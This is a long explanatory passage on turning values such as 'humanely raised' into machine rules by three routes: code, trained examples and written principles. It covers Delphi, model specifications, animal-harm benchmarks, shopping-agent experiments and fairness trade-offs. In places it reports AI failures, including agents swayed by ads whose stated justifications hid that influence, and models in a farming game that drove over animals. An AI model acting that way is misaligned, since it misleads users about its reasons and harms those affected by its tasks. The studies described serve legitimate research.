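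Another option, leaving values to philosophers and facts to scientists, is difficult because value judgements recur throughout a study, for example when a researcher decides how badly a bird must walk to count as lame. Alexandrova also thinks scientists learn something about values from their work. Psychologists came to consider attachment crucial to a child's well-being partly because they saw what institutions did to orphans. Similarly, an ethologist who has watched hens search for somewhere to lay has better grounds than most people for an opinion on nest boxes.

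Alexandrova warns that mixed claims risk *imposition*, when scientists apply a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject, and *inattention*, when scientists don't notice that they have made a value judgement. The Australian conclusion that sow stalls could meet pigs' welfare requirements was a mixed claim. Readers who saw it without the definition of welfare behind it would not have known that the definition gave little weight to frustration.

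She proposes that scientists state their value assumptions and check whether a finding still holds when the definition changes. The claim that broken bones reduce hens' welfare clearly holds, because an injured hen functions worse, feels worse and can do less of what hens naturally do. The comparison between free-range and caged flocks may depend on the definition, and in such cases she wants experts and the public to choose the definition together.

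A mixed claim can therefore be objective in the sense that people have openly examined its values, though it still contains values. The scientist must also keep her values out of the result once she has fixed the definition, the measures and the standard of evidence. A scientist who hates cages but has defined welfare as health and survival must report that caged hens have better welfare if they turn out to be healthier and live longer.

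## Three ways to give a machine a definition: code, examples and written principles

A programmer can give a machine a definition of "humanely raised" in three ways. She can write it as code, as the makers of the ingredient checkers did. She can train software on a large number of cases that people have already judged, so that it imitates their judgments. Or she can write the definition in ordinary sentences and have a language model apply it. Her choice affects the verdicts, even if she starts from the same definition.

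### Code: 52 versions of a speed limit

A speed limit looks easy to turn into code because it is already a number. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). They recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and gave 52 programmers the data and the route's speed limits. Each programmer worked alone to write a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets.

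According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the American military academy, and had two weeks for the task. The researchers told one group to implement "the letter of the law" and another to implement its intent. They gave a third group a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked, and explained it aloud.

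The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the programs' results for this one drive ranged from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. Some students, especially in the letter-of-the-law group, found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. The written specification reduced the differences between programs but did not eliminate them.

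The main reason is that a speed limit does not specify what counts as one violation. A police officer with a speed gun rarely has to think about this, because she takes a reading or two as the car passes and usually ignores a few miles per hour. But if a sensor takes readings continuously, its programmer has to decide. Suppose the sensor takes one reading per second, and a driver on a 50 mph road breaks the limit three times: for 40 seconds at 52 mph, for 20 seconds at 54 and for 10 seconds at 59.

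| Rule in the program | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One ticket per reading above the limit | 70 |
| One per unbroken stretch above the limit | 3 |
| One per stretch more than 5 mph above the limit | 1 |
| One per stretch more than 10 mph above the limit | 0 |

Counting unbroken stretches seems the most natural, but it treats some drivers strangely. A driver who alternates between 49 and 51 mph every second for a minute gets 30 tickets, while one who drives at 59 for the whole minute gets one. The programmer could merge stretches that are less than ten seconds apart, but she would then be choosing another number that isn't in the law.

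In the experiment, the car sometimes exceeded the speed limit on hills even though the driver had set the cruise control to it, which is a good reason for some tolerance. The Oxford Uehiro Centre post separates two complaints about such programs. A program can get the facts wrong, or it can get them right in a case where discretion would have been better. A more accurate sensor would help only with wrong facts.

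Rules for farms have the same gaps. The American guideline on "free range" chicken requires continuous, free access to the outside, which a certifier could check with a sensor on the barn door. A human inspector would probably never think to ask how many violations occur when a farmer shuts the birds in every night to protect them from foxes, but a program reading the sensor might record one per night, one per second or none.

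The students had no legal training, and reviews in a normal software project would have caught some of the stranger results. The students may not have supported their own rules, either. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that when the researchers asked whether they would want to drive under their own programs, all but one said no, and she said yes only if she could build in a way out for herself.

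Adding a legal expert to the team may not be enough to ensure that code applies the law correctly. For *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked fifteen teams to turn part of the American bankruptcy code into a tool that explains how the law applies to a user, based on her answers about her circumstances. Nine teams consisted only of computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. Most of the tools gave incorrect legal advice, even when the team had a legal expert, and the participants did not notice the errors. The tools tended to make the law look stricter than it is.

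With only six mixed teams, we can't tell whether the law students made the tools somewhat better. A certifier who pairs a programmer with an animal scientist should still test the result on farms whose correct verdict she already knows. Otherwise, the finished software can contain strange requirements. Escher and colleagues mention a benefits system in Colorado that asked applicants for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a word that appeared in none of the rules.

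Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, argue that the deeper problem is that a programmer has to make every decision about context in advance, and the program then treats identical inputs identically. She can include leniency, as with red-light cameras that allow a grace period of 0.1 or 0.2 seconds, but only for situations she has thought of. For example, a fixed limit on early animal deaths will fail a careful farmer who loses too many animals in a heatwave, unless the programmer allowed for heatwaves.

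Their solution is to keep human judgement somewhere in the process. A government that automates the detection of offences, for example, should leave people more room to decide what to do about them. A certifier could also let cameras count lame birds but leave the certificate decision to an inspector. The inspector might favour farmers she likes, and Hartzog and colleagues accept that more consistent automated decisions can reduce this kind of bias.

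### Examples: what Delphi learned

People can often judge cases well without being able to state the rule they are following, so a programmer could collect their judgements instead of writing the rule. Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI tried this for everyday morality with a system called Delphi, described in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021).

The Commonsense Norm Bank combines several existing datasets into about 1.7 million examples of people's judgements about everyday situations. Researchers had paid Americans to provide most of these judgements. The examples were then used to train a language model with 11 billion *weights*, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. During training, the model predicts the judgement for an example, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the recorded judgement more probable. After many adjustments,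 the model can also produce judgements about situations that are not in the data, without anyone writing down a rule such as "killing is wrong unless it saves a life".

Delphi could take account of context. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as okay, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong. A program that searched for forbidden words such as "killing" would have treated all three cases alike.

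Human raters agreed with up to 92.1% of Delphi's answers, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, a much larger language model of the time, when it was given no examples. But the test situations came from the same collection as the training data, so the 92.1% is weak evidence of how well Delphi would answer other kinds of questions. The public asked many such questions once the team put a demonstration online. In one widely reported case, Delphi rated committing genocide as acceptable "if it makes everybody happy". The phrase probably resembled the endings of many harmless examples in the training data.

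Users also found answers that were biased by race and gender. The team collected more judgements to train a corrected version, Delphi+, and *Can Machines Learn Morality?* includes a test based on the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Correcting this kind of software is slow because there is no faulty line of code to delete, so the developers have to add examples, retrain the model and check whether the new version does better.

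In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected to the whole idea of training a machine on people's moral judgements. They argued that the training data describe what some people think, while an answer such as "it's wrong" tells the user what to do. A judgement can be popular without being correct. They also objected to combining the views of people who disagree, and to judging a situation from a single sentence, which leaves out the context that a moral judgement needs.

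Suppose 100 people judge whether it is acceptable to eat eggs from caged hens, and 60 say yes. If the developers record only the majority's answer, the software learns that eating them is acceptable. It can score 100% on a test that uses the same labels while contradicting 40 of the 100 people. Recording that 60% said yes would keep this information, but an app that sorts eggs into two lists would still need a threshold for how many people must say yes.

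Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi was an experiment in predicting people's judgements and that nobody should use it for moral advice. They added warnings to the demonstration. They also argued that AI systems already make choices with moral consequences, so researchers should study how to teach them about morality. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), describes Delphi as predicting the moral judgements of people in the United States and acknowledges the model's limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases.

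The reply describes the research reasonably well but is a weaker defence of the demonstration, which answered people's questions with phrases like "you should" rather than predictions like "most Americans in our data would call this wrong". The difference matters for a word like "humane", because a classifier trained on verdicts from a time when most shoppers accepted battery cages would presumably have called the cages humane. Treating its output as the definition would be open to the same objection as Bridgman's operationalism.

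### Written principles: from a sentence to a verdict

Language models make it possible to give a machine the sentence itself. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described one way of training a model to follow written rules in *Constitutional AI* (2022):

1. The model answers a request.
2. It receives a written principle, such as an instruction to avoid harmful content, and criticises its own answer in light of it.
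3. It rewrites the answer, and the developers train the model on the rewritten version.
4. The model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better.
5. The developers use these choices to train a scoring model, whose scores guide further training.

The model still learns from examples, but it produces many of them itself by applying the principles. *Deliberative Alignment* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a related method in which a model learns the text of the safety rules and practises reasoning about them before it answers. A small company that can't train a model can put the rule in the instructions sent with each request. This is much cheaper, and the company can change the rule in a minute, but other text in the conversation may keep the model from following it.

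The principles that developers publish are fairly general. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 mostly explains what its Claude models should care about and why, and relies on their judgement more than on fixed rules. Its long list of considerations for Claude to weigh includes the welfare of non-human beings whose interests matter morally. This gives an app some reason to consider the welfare of hens, but it does not settle whether oysters are among those beings, or how much a hen's comfort counts against the price of a box of eggs. In van de Poel's terms, the document supplies a value and leaves most of the specification to the model.

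OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, contains more rules and illustrates many of them with sample conversations. Its stated overall aim is to benefit humanity. On contested moral questions, it generally directs the model to present the main viewpoints fairly instead of promoting one. A shopper who asks whether eggs from caged hens are humane might therefore get a summary of the disagreement. That is sensible for a chatbot, but an app that has to put the eggs on a list still needs a definite answer. Developers have sometimes consulted the public about such principles, but they decide the final text themselves.

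### When two readers of a rule disagree

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares these principles to laws. Lawmakers also write ambiguous rules, but legal systems have ways of dealing with them, such as conventions for how judges interpret a text and more detailed regulations from government agencies. The study argues that developers have no comparable mechanisms when they train AI systems on written rules.

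Luxi He and her co-authors tested two ways to make language models more consistent when judging whether a response complies with a rule. The first was to give the models instructions for interpreting the rule, inspired by the conventions that judges follow. The second was to rewrite the rules repeatedly to make them less ambiguous. Both made a panel of models more consistent on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, though *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* claims only "initial promise".

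Suppose the rule is "Do not encourage cruelty to animals", and the response is a recipe that involves dropping a live lobster into boiling water. Three of five judges accept the recipe and two reject it. If somebody rewrites the rule as "Do not recommend a way of killing an animal if a less painful way is practical", all five reject the recipe. The judges are more consistent, but the rule has also become stricter. Another rewrite, "Do not encourage cruelty to mammals or birds", would make all five accept the recipe.

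Measuring consistency can't show which rewrite is better, since both make the judges unanimous. Choosing between them means deciding whether a lobster's pain matters. A pipeline that automatically keeps whichever wording produces the most agreement would settle that question without anyone noticing. Developers could reduce this risk by having a person read every rewritten rule together with the cases whose verdicts changed.

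Principles can also be clear individually and still conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a test with over 300,000 scenarios, each of which forces a model to prioritise one value over another. In a scenario of this type, a restaurant owner might ask for the cheapest egg supplier, and the model would have to choose between helping her save money and bringing up how the hens are treated. Jifan Zhang and colleagues collected answers from twelve leading language models and measured how much the answers differed in the values they favoured.

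The twelve models came from several companies and did not all have the same written principles, so some disagreement was to be expected. A more informative test compared OpenAI's own models with OpenAI's published specification. In the scenarios where models disagreed most, OpenAI's models violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often as elsewhere. The study attributes the problems to principles that contradict each other, ambiguous wording, and rules too coarse to separate a good response from a mediocre one.

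The ratio does not measure how common violations are. If they occurred in 1% of the ordinary scenarios, for example, they would occur in 5 to 13% of the difficult ones, so the models would still comply most of the time. The researchers also deliberately looked for conflicts, which are rare in everyday requests for recipes. But someone writing a definition can use the method by giving several models the same draft and the same hundred farms, then looking first at the farms the models classify differently.

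Agreement between models is weaker evidence, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistake. The study also found that families of models differ systematically in which values they prioritise, so a company that switches its app to another developer's model may change what "humane" means in the app without editing the definition.

### Testing how models treat animals

A written principle about animals might have little effect on what a model writes, so researchers have built tests to check. AnimalHarmBench, which Arturs Kanepajs and colleagues presented in *What do Large Language Models Say About Animals?* (2025), contains 1,850 questions based on the titles of Reddit posts and 2,500 synthetic questions that combine 50 categories of animal, such as cats and reptiles, with 50 scenarios. Some ask openly how people should treat an animal, others pose a practical problem that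 could end in harm, and others ask how much money would be worth spending to prevent harm. The researchers kept 30% of the questions private so that developers could not train their models on the whole test.

AnimalHarmBench defines harm by its consequences. A response scores badly if it could increase harm to animals and well if it could reduce it. Language models grade the responses, and the researchers corrected the scores because such models tend to favour their own answers. Scores differed significantly between models, kinds of animals and kinds of questions. Newer versions have since replaced the models tested, so the original ranking is a poor guide to which model to use now.

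The correction for self-preference doesn't remove a bias that all the graders share. Suppose a user asks how to get rid of mice in her kitchen, and one model recommends sealing the gaps while another recommends a snap trap. A well-placed trap that kills instantly might cause less suffering than sealing mice inside a wall where they starve, but most graders would presumably prefer sealing the gaps. A grader that associates traps with harm could overlook the starving mice, and the other graders might too, because they learned from similar text. Asking people who know about mice to grade a sample of the answers would be a good check.

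A later version, AnimalHarmBench 2.0, grades responses on separate dimensions, such as whether they recognise that an animal can feel and whether they are open about trade-offs. Separate scores are more informative than a single one, much as a shopper learns more about a farm from four welfare scores than from their average. But this grading could also reward a model that writes movingly about hens' feelings and then recommends the cheapest eggs from caged hens.

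In *Speciesism in AI*, Monika Jotautaitė and colleagues (2025) used a benchmark of 1,003 items to test whether models recognise speciesist statements and whether they consider such statements morally wrong. Speciesism is discrimination based on species, such as giving a pig's pain less weight than a dog's merely because it is a pig. The models reliably recognised the statements but rarely condemned them. When asked for longer texts, they frequently rationalised harm to farmed animals but refused to do so for other animals.

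A model could do well on AnimalHarmBench and badly on this test, for instance by giving kind advice about pigs while accepting the view that pigs matter less than people. That is a failing only if speciesism is wrong, and most people probably don't think it is. Treating farmed animals differently from other animals is harder to defend, because a pig and a dog suffer in similar ways, though the inconsistency may reflect what most people write.

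These tests mostly examine what a model writes, which may not predict what it does when it can spend a user's money. For instance, discounts and advertisements often swayed the browsing agents that Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested. To test a shopping agent's concern for animals, researchers would have to offer it a cheaper box of eggs from caged hens and check which eggs it puts in the basket.

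### What such a score can measure

*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), by Travis LaCroix and Alexandra Sasha Luccioni, argues that nobody can build a benchmark that measures how ethical an AI system is. Applied to these tests, the argument is roughly that a benchmark compares a system's answers with correct ones, and people can agree on the correct answers for pictures of cats but not for moral questions. If there are objective moral truths, we have no agreed way of finding them, and if there are none, the "correct" answers are just the values of a particular group. So a high score shows only that the system agrees with whoever wrote or graded the answers.

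LaCroix and Luccioni are especially critical of tests built on moral dilemmas, such as which pedestrian a self-driving car should hit. Philosophers invented these dilemmas to examine people's intuitions and compare theories, so the dilemmas don't come with correct answers, and taking a vote doesn't produce them.

The argument against a single score for "ethics" is strong, but not all moral questions are dilemmas. If a teenager asks how to torture a cat and a model gives him instructions, the model has failed by the standards of practically every moral view people hold. We can say this without settling whether moral truths are objective, just as we can mark a sum wrong without a theory of numbers. A benchmark of such cases could identify terrible models, though it could not rank the acceptable ones.

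LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about values instead of ethics, because this forces people to specify whose values they mean. By this standard, the objection mostly doesn't apply to AnimalHarmBench, because it is clear from the name that the benchmark measures harm to animals, and someone who doesn't care about animals can ignore it. It would be misleading only if a company advertised a high score as proof that its model was ethical.

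### A flock indoors during bird flu

When bird flu spreads, governments sometimes order farmers to keep free-range hens indoors. If a shopping app requires that hens can go outside every day, its developer must decide how to apply that rule during such an order.

If the rule is in code, the app treats all affected farms alike and removes them on the first morning. The programmer can see exactly why and add an exception for government orders, but she then has to decide how long it lasts. For several years, the European Union let farmers keep the free-range label for up to 16 weeks of such an order. After that, they had to sell the eggs as barn eggs, even though they were still following the order.

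A classifier that learned from people's judgements might accept the farms if enough of its examples involved sick animals or protective confinement. But it might also accept a farmer who keeps her hens indoors all year and describes this as protecting their health, because the two descriptions are similar. The developer could find out only by testing both descriptions, and probably several rewordings of each.

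A language model given the written rule could infer that outdoor access is for the hens' benefit and that an outbreak is a good reason to suspend it. Open texture makes new cases like this unavoidable, and language models handle them best because nobody has to foresee them. The same flexibility lets a model excuse violations. If a company's website calls permanent confinement "biosecurity", one model may treat this as a valid exception and another may not.

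| | Code | Examples | Written principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same farm, checked twice | same verdict | same verdict, unless the description changes | may differ between runs, and more so between models |
| A new kind of case | applies the old rule or gives an error | guesses from similar cases | can reason from the rule's purpose, sometimes badly |
| Finding out why | read the code | test many cases | read the principle, then test many cases |

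The 52 speeding programs complicate the first row. Each would give the same verdict every time it ran, but their results ranged from no tickets to one per reading. Apps can therefore each be consistent and still differ widely from one another, even when all the programmers started from the same rule. A shopper who uses one app may never find out that another programmer's app would have given the opposite verdict.

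Code is only easy to inspect if its owner publishes it. Robohub reports that at the conference where Shay and colleagues presented their experiment, the law professor Harry Surden pointed out that tax-preparation software contains many judgements about the law, which the American tax authority more or less accepts without question. Taxpayers can't read the rules in that software. Everyone can read a published principle, but nobody can see how the model applies it. Asking the model for its reasons helps only partly, since the browsing agents gave justifications that hid the influence of advertisements.

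A developer can combine the methods to avoid some of these weaknesses. A language model could read a farm's website and record a few facts, such as how many hours a day the hens can go outside and why they were last kept in. Published code would then apply the limits to those facts and send unusual cases, such as an outbreak, to a person. If a farm ended up on the wrong list, the developer could check whether the model had misread the website or whether the limit was bad.

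## What a definition decides about errors, missing information and conflicting measures

An app can read every farm's website correctly and still be unable to apply its rule, because many farms don't publish the necessary facts. Suppose a shopper tells her app to buy only humanely raised eggs, meaning eggs from hens that can go outside every day. The shop stocks five cartons.

| Carton | Label | Price | Outdoor space per hen | Evidence |
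|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Farm fresh" | $3 | not stated | none |
| B | "Cage free" | $4 | none, the hens live in a barn | current certificate |
| C | "Humanely raised" | $5 | not stated | company's statement that the hens go out daily |
| D | "Free range" | $6 | 2 sq ft | current certificate |
| E | "Pasture raised" | $9 | 22 sq ft | certificate that expired last month |

The assistant buys the cheapest carton that passes. To decide which cartons pass, it needs a minimum for outdoor space and a rule for missing evidence. It could treat missing evidence as a pass, as the simple vegan checker did with ingredients that weren't on its list. It could accept whatever the company states, including an old certificate, but reject the carton if the company states nothing. Or it could require a current certificate.

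| Minimum space per hen | Gaps pass | Company's word is enough | Current certificate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | A, $3 | C, $5 | D, $6 |
| 2 sq ft | A, $3 | D, $6 | D, $6 |
| 20 sq ft | A, $3 | E, $9 | nothing |

The same instruction could get the shopper any of four cartons, or no eggs. If missing information counts as a pass, raising the minimum has no effect, because the assistant always buys the carton with the least evidence. This policy also rewards secrecy. Carton B fails only because its company admits that the hens live in a barn, and it would pass if the company published nothing about them. If the assistant insists on certificates, carton E fails, although its hens probably have as much grass as they had last month.

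Few people would stick to the rule if the eggs cost $40, even though the word "only" suggests that price should not override it. Suppose the shopper insists on a current certificate but lets the assistant drop the outdoor requirement if meeting it adds more than $1 to the price. Carton D costs $2 more than B, so the assistant buys B, whose hens never go outside. With an allowance of $2, it buys D. If she instead sets a budget of $5 and keeps the rule fixed, the assistant should buy nothing and tell her why, but then her husband may pick up carton A on his way home.

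### How sure the assistant should be

Instead of treating all gaps alike, the assistant could estimate the probability *q* that each carton qualifies. Let *a* be the cost of a false acceptance and *r* the cost of a false rejection, and assume that correct verdicts cost nothing. If the assistant accepts a carton, it is wrong with probability 1 − *q*, so the expected cost is (1 − *q*) × *a*. If it rejects the carton, the expected cost is *q* × *r*. It should accept when

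(1 − q) × a ≤ q × r

Adding *q* × *a* to both sides gives *a* ≤ *q* × (*a* + *r*), so the rule is to accept when

q ≥ a / (a + r)

The threshold depends only on how bad it is to wrongly accept a carton relative to wrongly rejecting one. If both mistakes are equally bad, the assistant should accept any carton that is at least 50% likely to qualify. If wrongly accepting is 9 times as bad, the threshold rises to 90%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold rises to 99%.

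Suppose the minimum is 2 square feet, and the assistant estimates *q* at 0.05 for A, 0 for B, 0.6 for C, 0.97 for D and 0.93 for E. The estimate for A is low because a company whose hens go outside would usually advertise it. If buying from a farm that doesn't qualify is as bad as passing over one that does, the assistant buys C. If it is 9 times as bad, the assistant buys D. If it is 99 times as bad, the assistant buys nothing, because even D, which has a current certificate, has a 3% chance of not qualifying.

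The assistant could also look for more evidence, for example by writing to the farm. An enquiry that would settle the question is worth up to the smaller of the two expected losses. At 9 to 1, accepting C has an expected loss of 3.6 and rejecting it has an expected loss of 0.6, so the enquiry is worth up to 0.6. If the shopper buys eggs every week, both expected losses are 52 times as large over a year, but one letter may be enough. This makes the case for checking much stronger without changing the threshold for acceptance.

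The formula treats every false acceptance as equally bad, although accepting a farm that gives its hens 1.9 square feet each is a much smaller mistake than accepting one that cages them. It also needs accurate probabilities, so about nine in ten of the cartons that the assistant rates at 0.9 should qualify. A language model's stated probabilities may never have been tested this way.

### Why the costs are a moral judgement

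Weighting false acceptances 9 to 1 against false rejections means treating one purchase from a bad farm as being as bad as nine refusals of a good one. A false acceptance sends money to a farm that treats its hens badly, and it deceives the shopper. A false rejection makes her pay more or go without eggs, and a good farmer loses a sale. Two people who agree about every farm can still choose different ratios because they disagree about how much a hen's suffering counts against a person's money.

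A developer could ask shoppers how much they would pay to prevent each mistake. The answers would help predict which assistant shoppers would like, but they couldn't replace this judgement, because they would count the hens' interests only as much as shoppers care about them.

Some people would refuse to state a ratio because they think buying cruelly produced eggs is forbidden, however many breakfasts they miss as a result. Followed strictly, this view rules out any carton that leaves some doubt, which in practice means every carton in the shop. Someone who holds it may be happy to give up eggs. Otherwise she has to accept some risk, and the amount she accepts implies a ratio, even if she dislikes the idea.

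A higher ratio is also not always better for hens. At 99 to 1, the farmer who produced carton D gets no reward for letting his hens out, and the shopper may get so tired of having no eggs that she turns the rule off. A developer who never thinks about this still chooses a ratio, because an assistant that accepts anything more likely than not to qualify treats both mistakes as equally bad.

### What AI shopping agents respond to

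Today's shopping agents don't apply such a formula unless a developer adds it, so what they buy depends partly on how they react to labels, prices and page layout. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues tested this in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), using a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose a product for a typical person. For each of eight categories, such as toothpaste and washing machines, they generated 500 versions of the page, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and tags.

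An "Overall Pick" tag raised the chance that a model would select a product from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. The tag could offset a price increase of 65% to 138%. A "Sponsored" tag lowered the chance from 10% to 8 or 9%. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to select a product when it was moved from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row. Telling the models to ignore position hardly helped. But the newest models almost always obeyed a stated budget, colour or brand, so a shopper who can define "humanely raised" in terms as checkable as a brand has a better chance of getting it.

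Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured in money how much labels influence a model's choices. They showed a model two matched products, either headphones or coffee machines, and added a sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts." to one of them. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The audit covered seven models and 113,472 trials, and it balanced the order of the products.

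At equal prices, six of the sentences or framings had similar effects: the option each one favoured was chosen at least 95% of the time. But the price premium that cancelled the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, which is 8 cents to $1.07 on a $5 carton of eggs. An agent that always picks the humane carton when prices are equal might stop picking it if it costs a few cents more.

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran more than 80,000 trials in which 17 models chose between two products. They added nudges such as "This product is a best seller!" and varied which product the agent saw first. They conclude that agents are more susceptible than people, which is true of the agents' average response to all the factors together but less so of their response to the nudges alone. When 30 people judged the same pairs, a nudge raised a product's chance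 of selection by 9.9 percentage points. Eight of the models reacted more strongly, by up to 37 points, but the other nine reacted less.

Cherep and colleagues also gave six of the models a short description of the user, such as that she was on a tight budget. The models then chose mainly by the stated preference and largely ignored everything else. If the egg shopper mentions both her budget and her concern for hens, an agent that behaves this way may follow one and neglect the other.

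None of the main labels in these three experiments was an ethical claim, so the experiments don't show how much more an agent would pay for eggs labelled "humanely raised". The price method could easily measure this. A researcher would put the phrase on one of two identical cartons, find the premium, and repeat the test with a definition of the phrase that mentions only the hens' feed. If the premium stayed the same, the agent would be paying for the phrase regardless of what it meant.

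*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI models make ethical choices that are not labelled as ethical. Ten models booked activities for travellers who never mentioned animal welfare. Each of 13 scenarios offered six to eight options, including at least one that exploits animals, such as a bullfight or a camel ride. The researchers varied prices, ratings and order, and recorded 156 results per model. Random choice would have avoided the harmful options 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided them 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models avoided them 19 to 40% of the time.

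These low scores are hard to interpret, because the researchers made a harmful option the closest match to each request. Someone who asks for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville may well want the bullfight, and nobody has yet tested what human travel agents would book. The second half of the experiment is more relevant to the egg shopper, because the researchers told the models that they worked for a company that favours experiences good for "the people, animals, and places" involved. Avoidance of harmful options rose by between 17 and 77 percentage points, but GPT-4.1 still reached only 54%. A general statement of values therefore helps, but it does not reliably exclude harmful options.

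Whether a model will give something up to avoid harm can also depend on a few lines of its instructions. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh et al., 2026) describes a farming game in which nine models drove tractors and could usually steer around an animal by using two units of fuel from a tank of about 200. When the instructions listed morality among the things that counted, five of the six reasoning models drove over fewer than 6% of the animals they met. Without that line, all six drove over more than 84%. With the morality line still in place, adding four lines about how the tractor worked raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from 4% to 39%.

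The models may have treated the animals as pieces in a game, so these rates don't predict how they would shop. But the rates are a good reason not to rely on prompt wording alone. A developer who wants "only" to be a strict requirement should use ordinary code to remove the cartons that fail it before the model compares the rest.

### When people produce to the measure

Sellers can also adapt to the agents. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The product was unchanged, but its share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying model, though most individual rewrites had no significant effect.

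This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to become a worse guide to what it was meant to track once people are rewarded for meeting it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation in 1975 about governments that tried to control the economy through statistics such as the money supply. Outdoor access is a fairly good sign of a caring farmer while nobody pays extra for it. Once it brings a higher price, farmers who care only about the price have a reason to provide the cheapest version.

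US organic rules required that poultry have access to the outdoors, and organic eggs sell for more than ordinary ones. The US Department of Agriculture's rule *National Organic Program (NOP); Organic Livestock and Poultry Practices* (2017) reports that some farms provided large open-air areas, while others used screened and covered enclosures called "porches". The National Organic Coalition's *New Organic Animal Welfare Rules are Now Final* (2023) cites the department's figure that 70% of certified organic eggs came from operations that used porches for outdoor access.

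Some of these farmers would probably have built porches anyway, since a roof and screens keep out foxes and the wild birds that spread flu. But shoppers who pictured hens on grass were often buying eggs from hens that had a porch instead.

The department withdrew the 2017 rule in 2018, before the new requirements took effect, and did not issue another until November 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *USDA’s Organic Livestock and Poultry Standards Regulations* describes a process that took more than a decade, with much of the disagreement about outdoor access and porches. The 2023 rule bars farms from counting porches as outdoor space and sets minimum indoor and outdoor space requirements, according to USDA's *OLPS Fact Sheet*. It gave farms one year to comply with most of the rule and five years to comply with some parts.

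The department also changed a measure that inspectors would have struggled to apply. The National Organic Coalition reports that the department dropped the word "maximal" from the vegetation requirement as too subjective, and instead raised the share of outdoor space that must be soil with vegetation from 50% to 75%.

These changes make the old shortcut impossible, but a farmer could still provide a good field that the hens rarely enter. Counting the hens outside would be harder to exploit, because the easiest ways to raise that number, such as planting trees for shade, also make the field better for hens. The count would still be misleading if the farmer chased the flock out before an announced inspection. An inspector could visit unannounced or combine several measures, so that a farmer who games one does badly on another.

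### Two measures of fairness that conflict

Combining measures works only if a farm or a program can satisfy them all, and sometimes it can't satisfy two reasonable measures of the same value. The best-known example concerns COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in a Florida county who were not arrested again within two years, the program had wrongly rated about 45% of Black defendants as higher-risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both races.

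Both sides could be right, as Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) explains with a formula:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

- *p*, the *base rate*, is the share of a group who reoffend.
- *PPV*, the *positive predictive value*, is the share of people rated high-risk who do reoffend.
- *FNR*, the *false negative rate*, is the share of reoffenders whom the program rates low-risk.
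- *FPR*, the *false positive rate*, is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the program rates high-risk anyway.

The formula follows from counting people. Take two groups of 1,000, with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders rated high-risk (80%) | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone rated high-risk | 500 | 200 |
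| Wrongly rated high-risk | 100 | 40 |
| Don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, and the program misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But a person who would not reoffend is four times as likely to get a high-risk rating in the first group as in the second. The difference in the groups' reoffending rates is enough to produce this gap, even if nobody treats the groups differently.

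Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for programs that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. People might want a score of 30% to mean a 30% risk of reoffending in every group. They might also want the average score of people who reoffend to be the same in every group, and likewise for people who don't. A program can meet all three conditions only if the groups reoffend at equal rates or the program predicts perfectly.

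The conflict depends mainly on neither of these exceptions holding. If a program never made a mistake, PPV would be 1 and the false positive rate would be zero in both groups. If the base rate *p* were the same in both groups, the formula would give them the same false positive rate. In practice, base rates often differ and no program predicts crime perfectly.

One reply is that fairness does not require equal false positive rates. The philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) imagines people in two rooms, each holding a coin with a known bias. A program that predicts each toss from that coin's bias is surely fair to everyone, but its error rates can differ between the rooms because they contain different mixes of coins. The argument is convincing for coins but less reassuring for defendants, because people don't get their base rates at random and past discrimination may have helped cause the difference.

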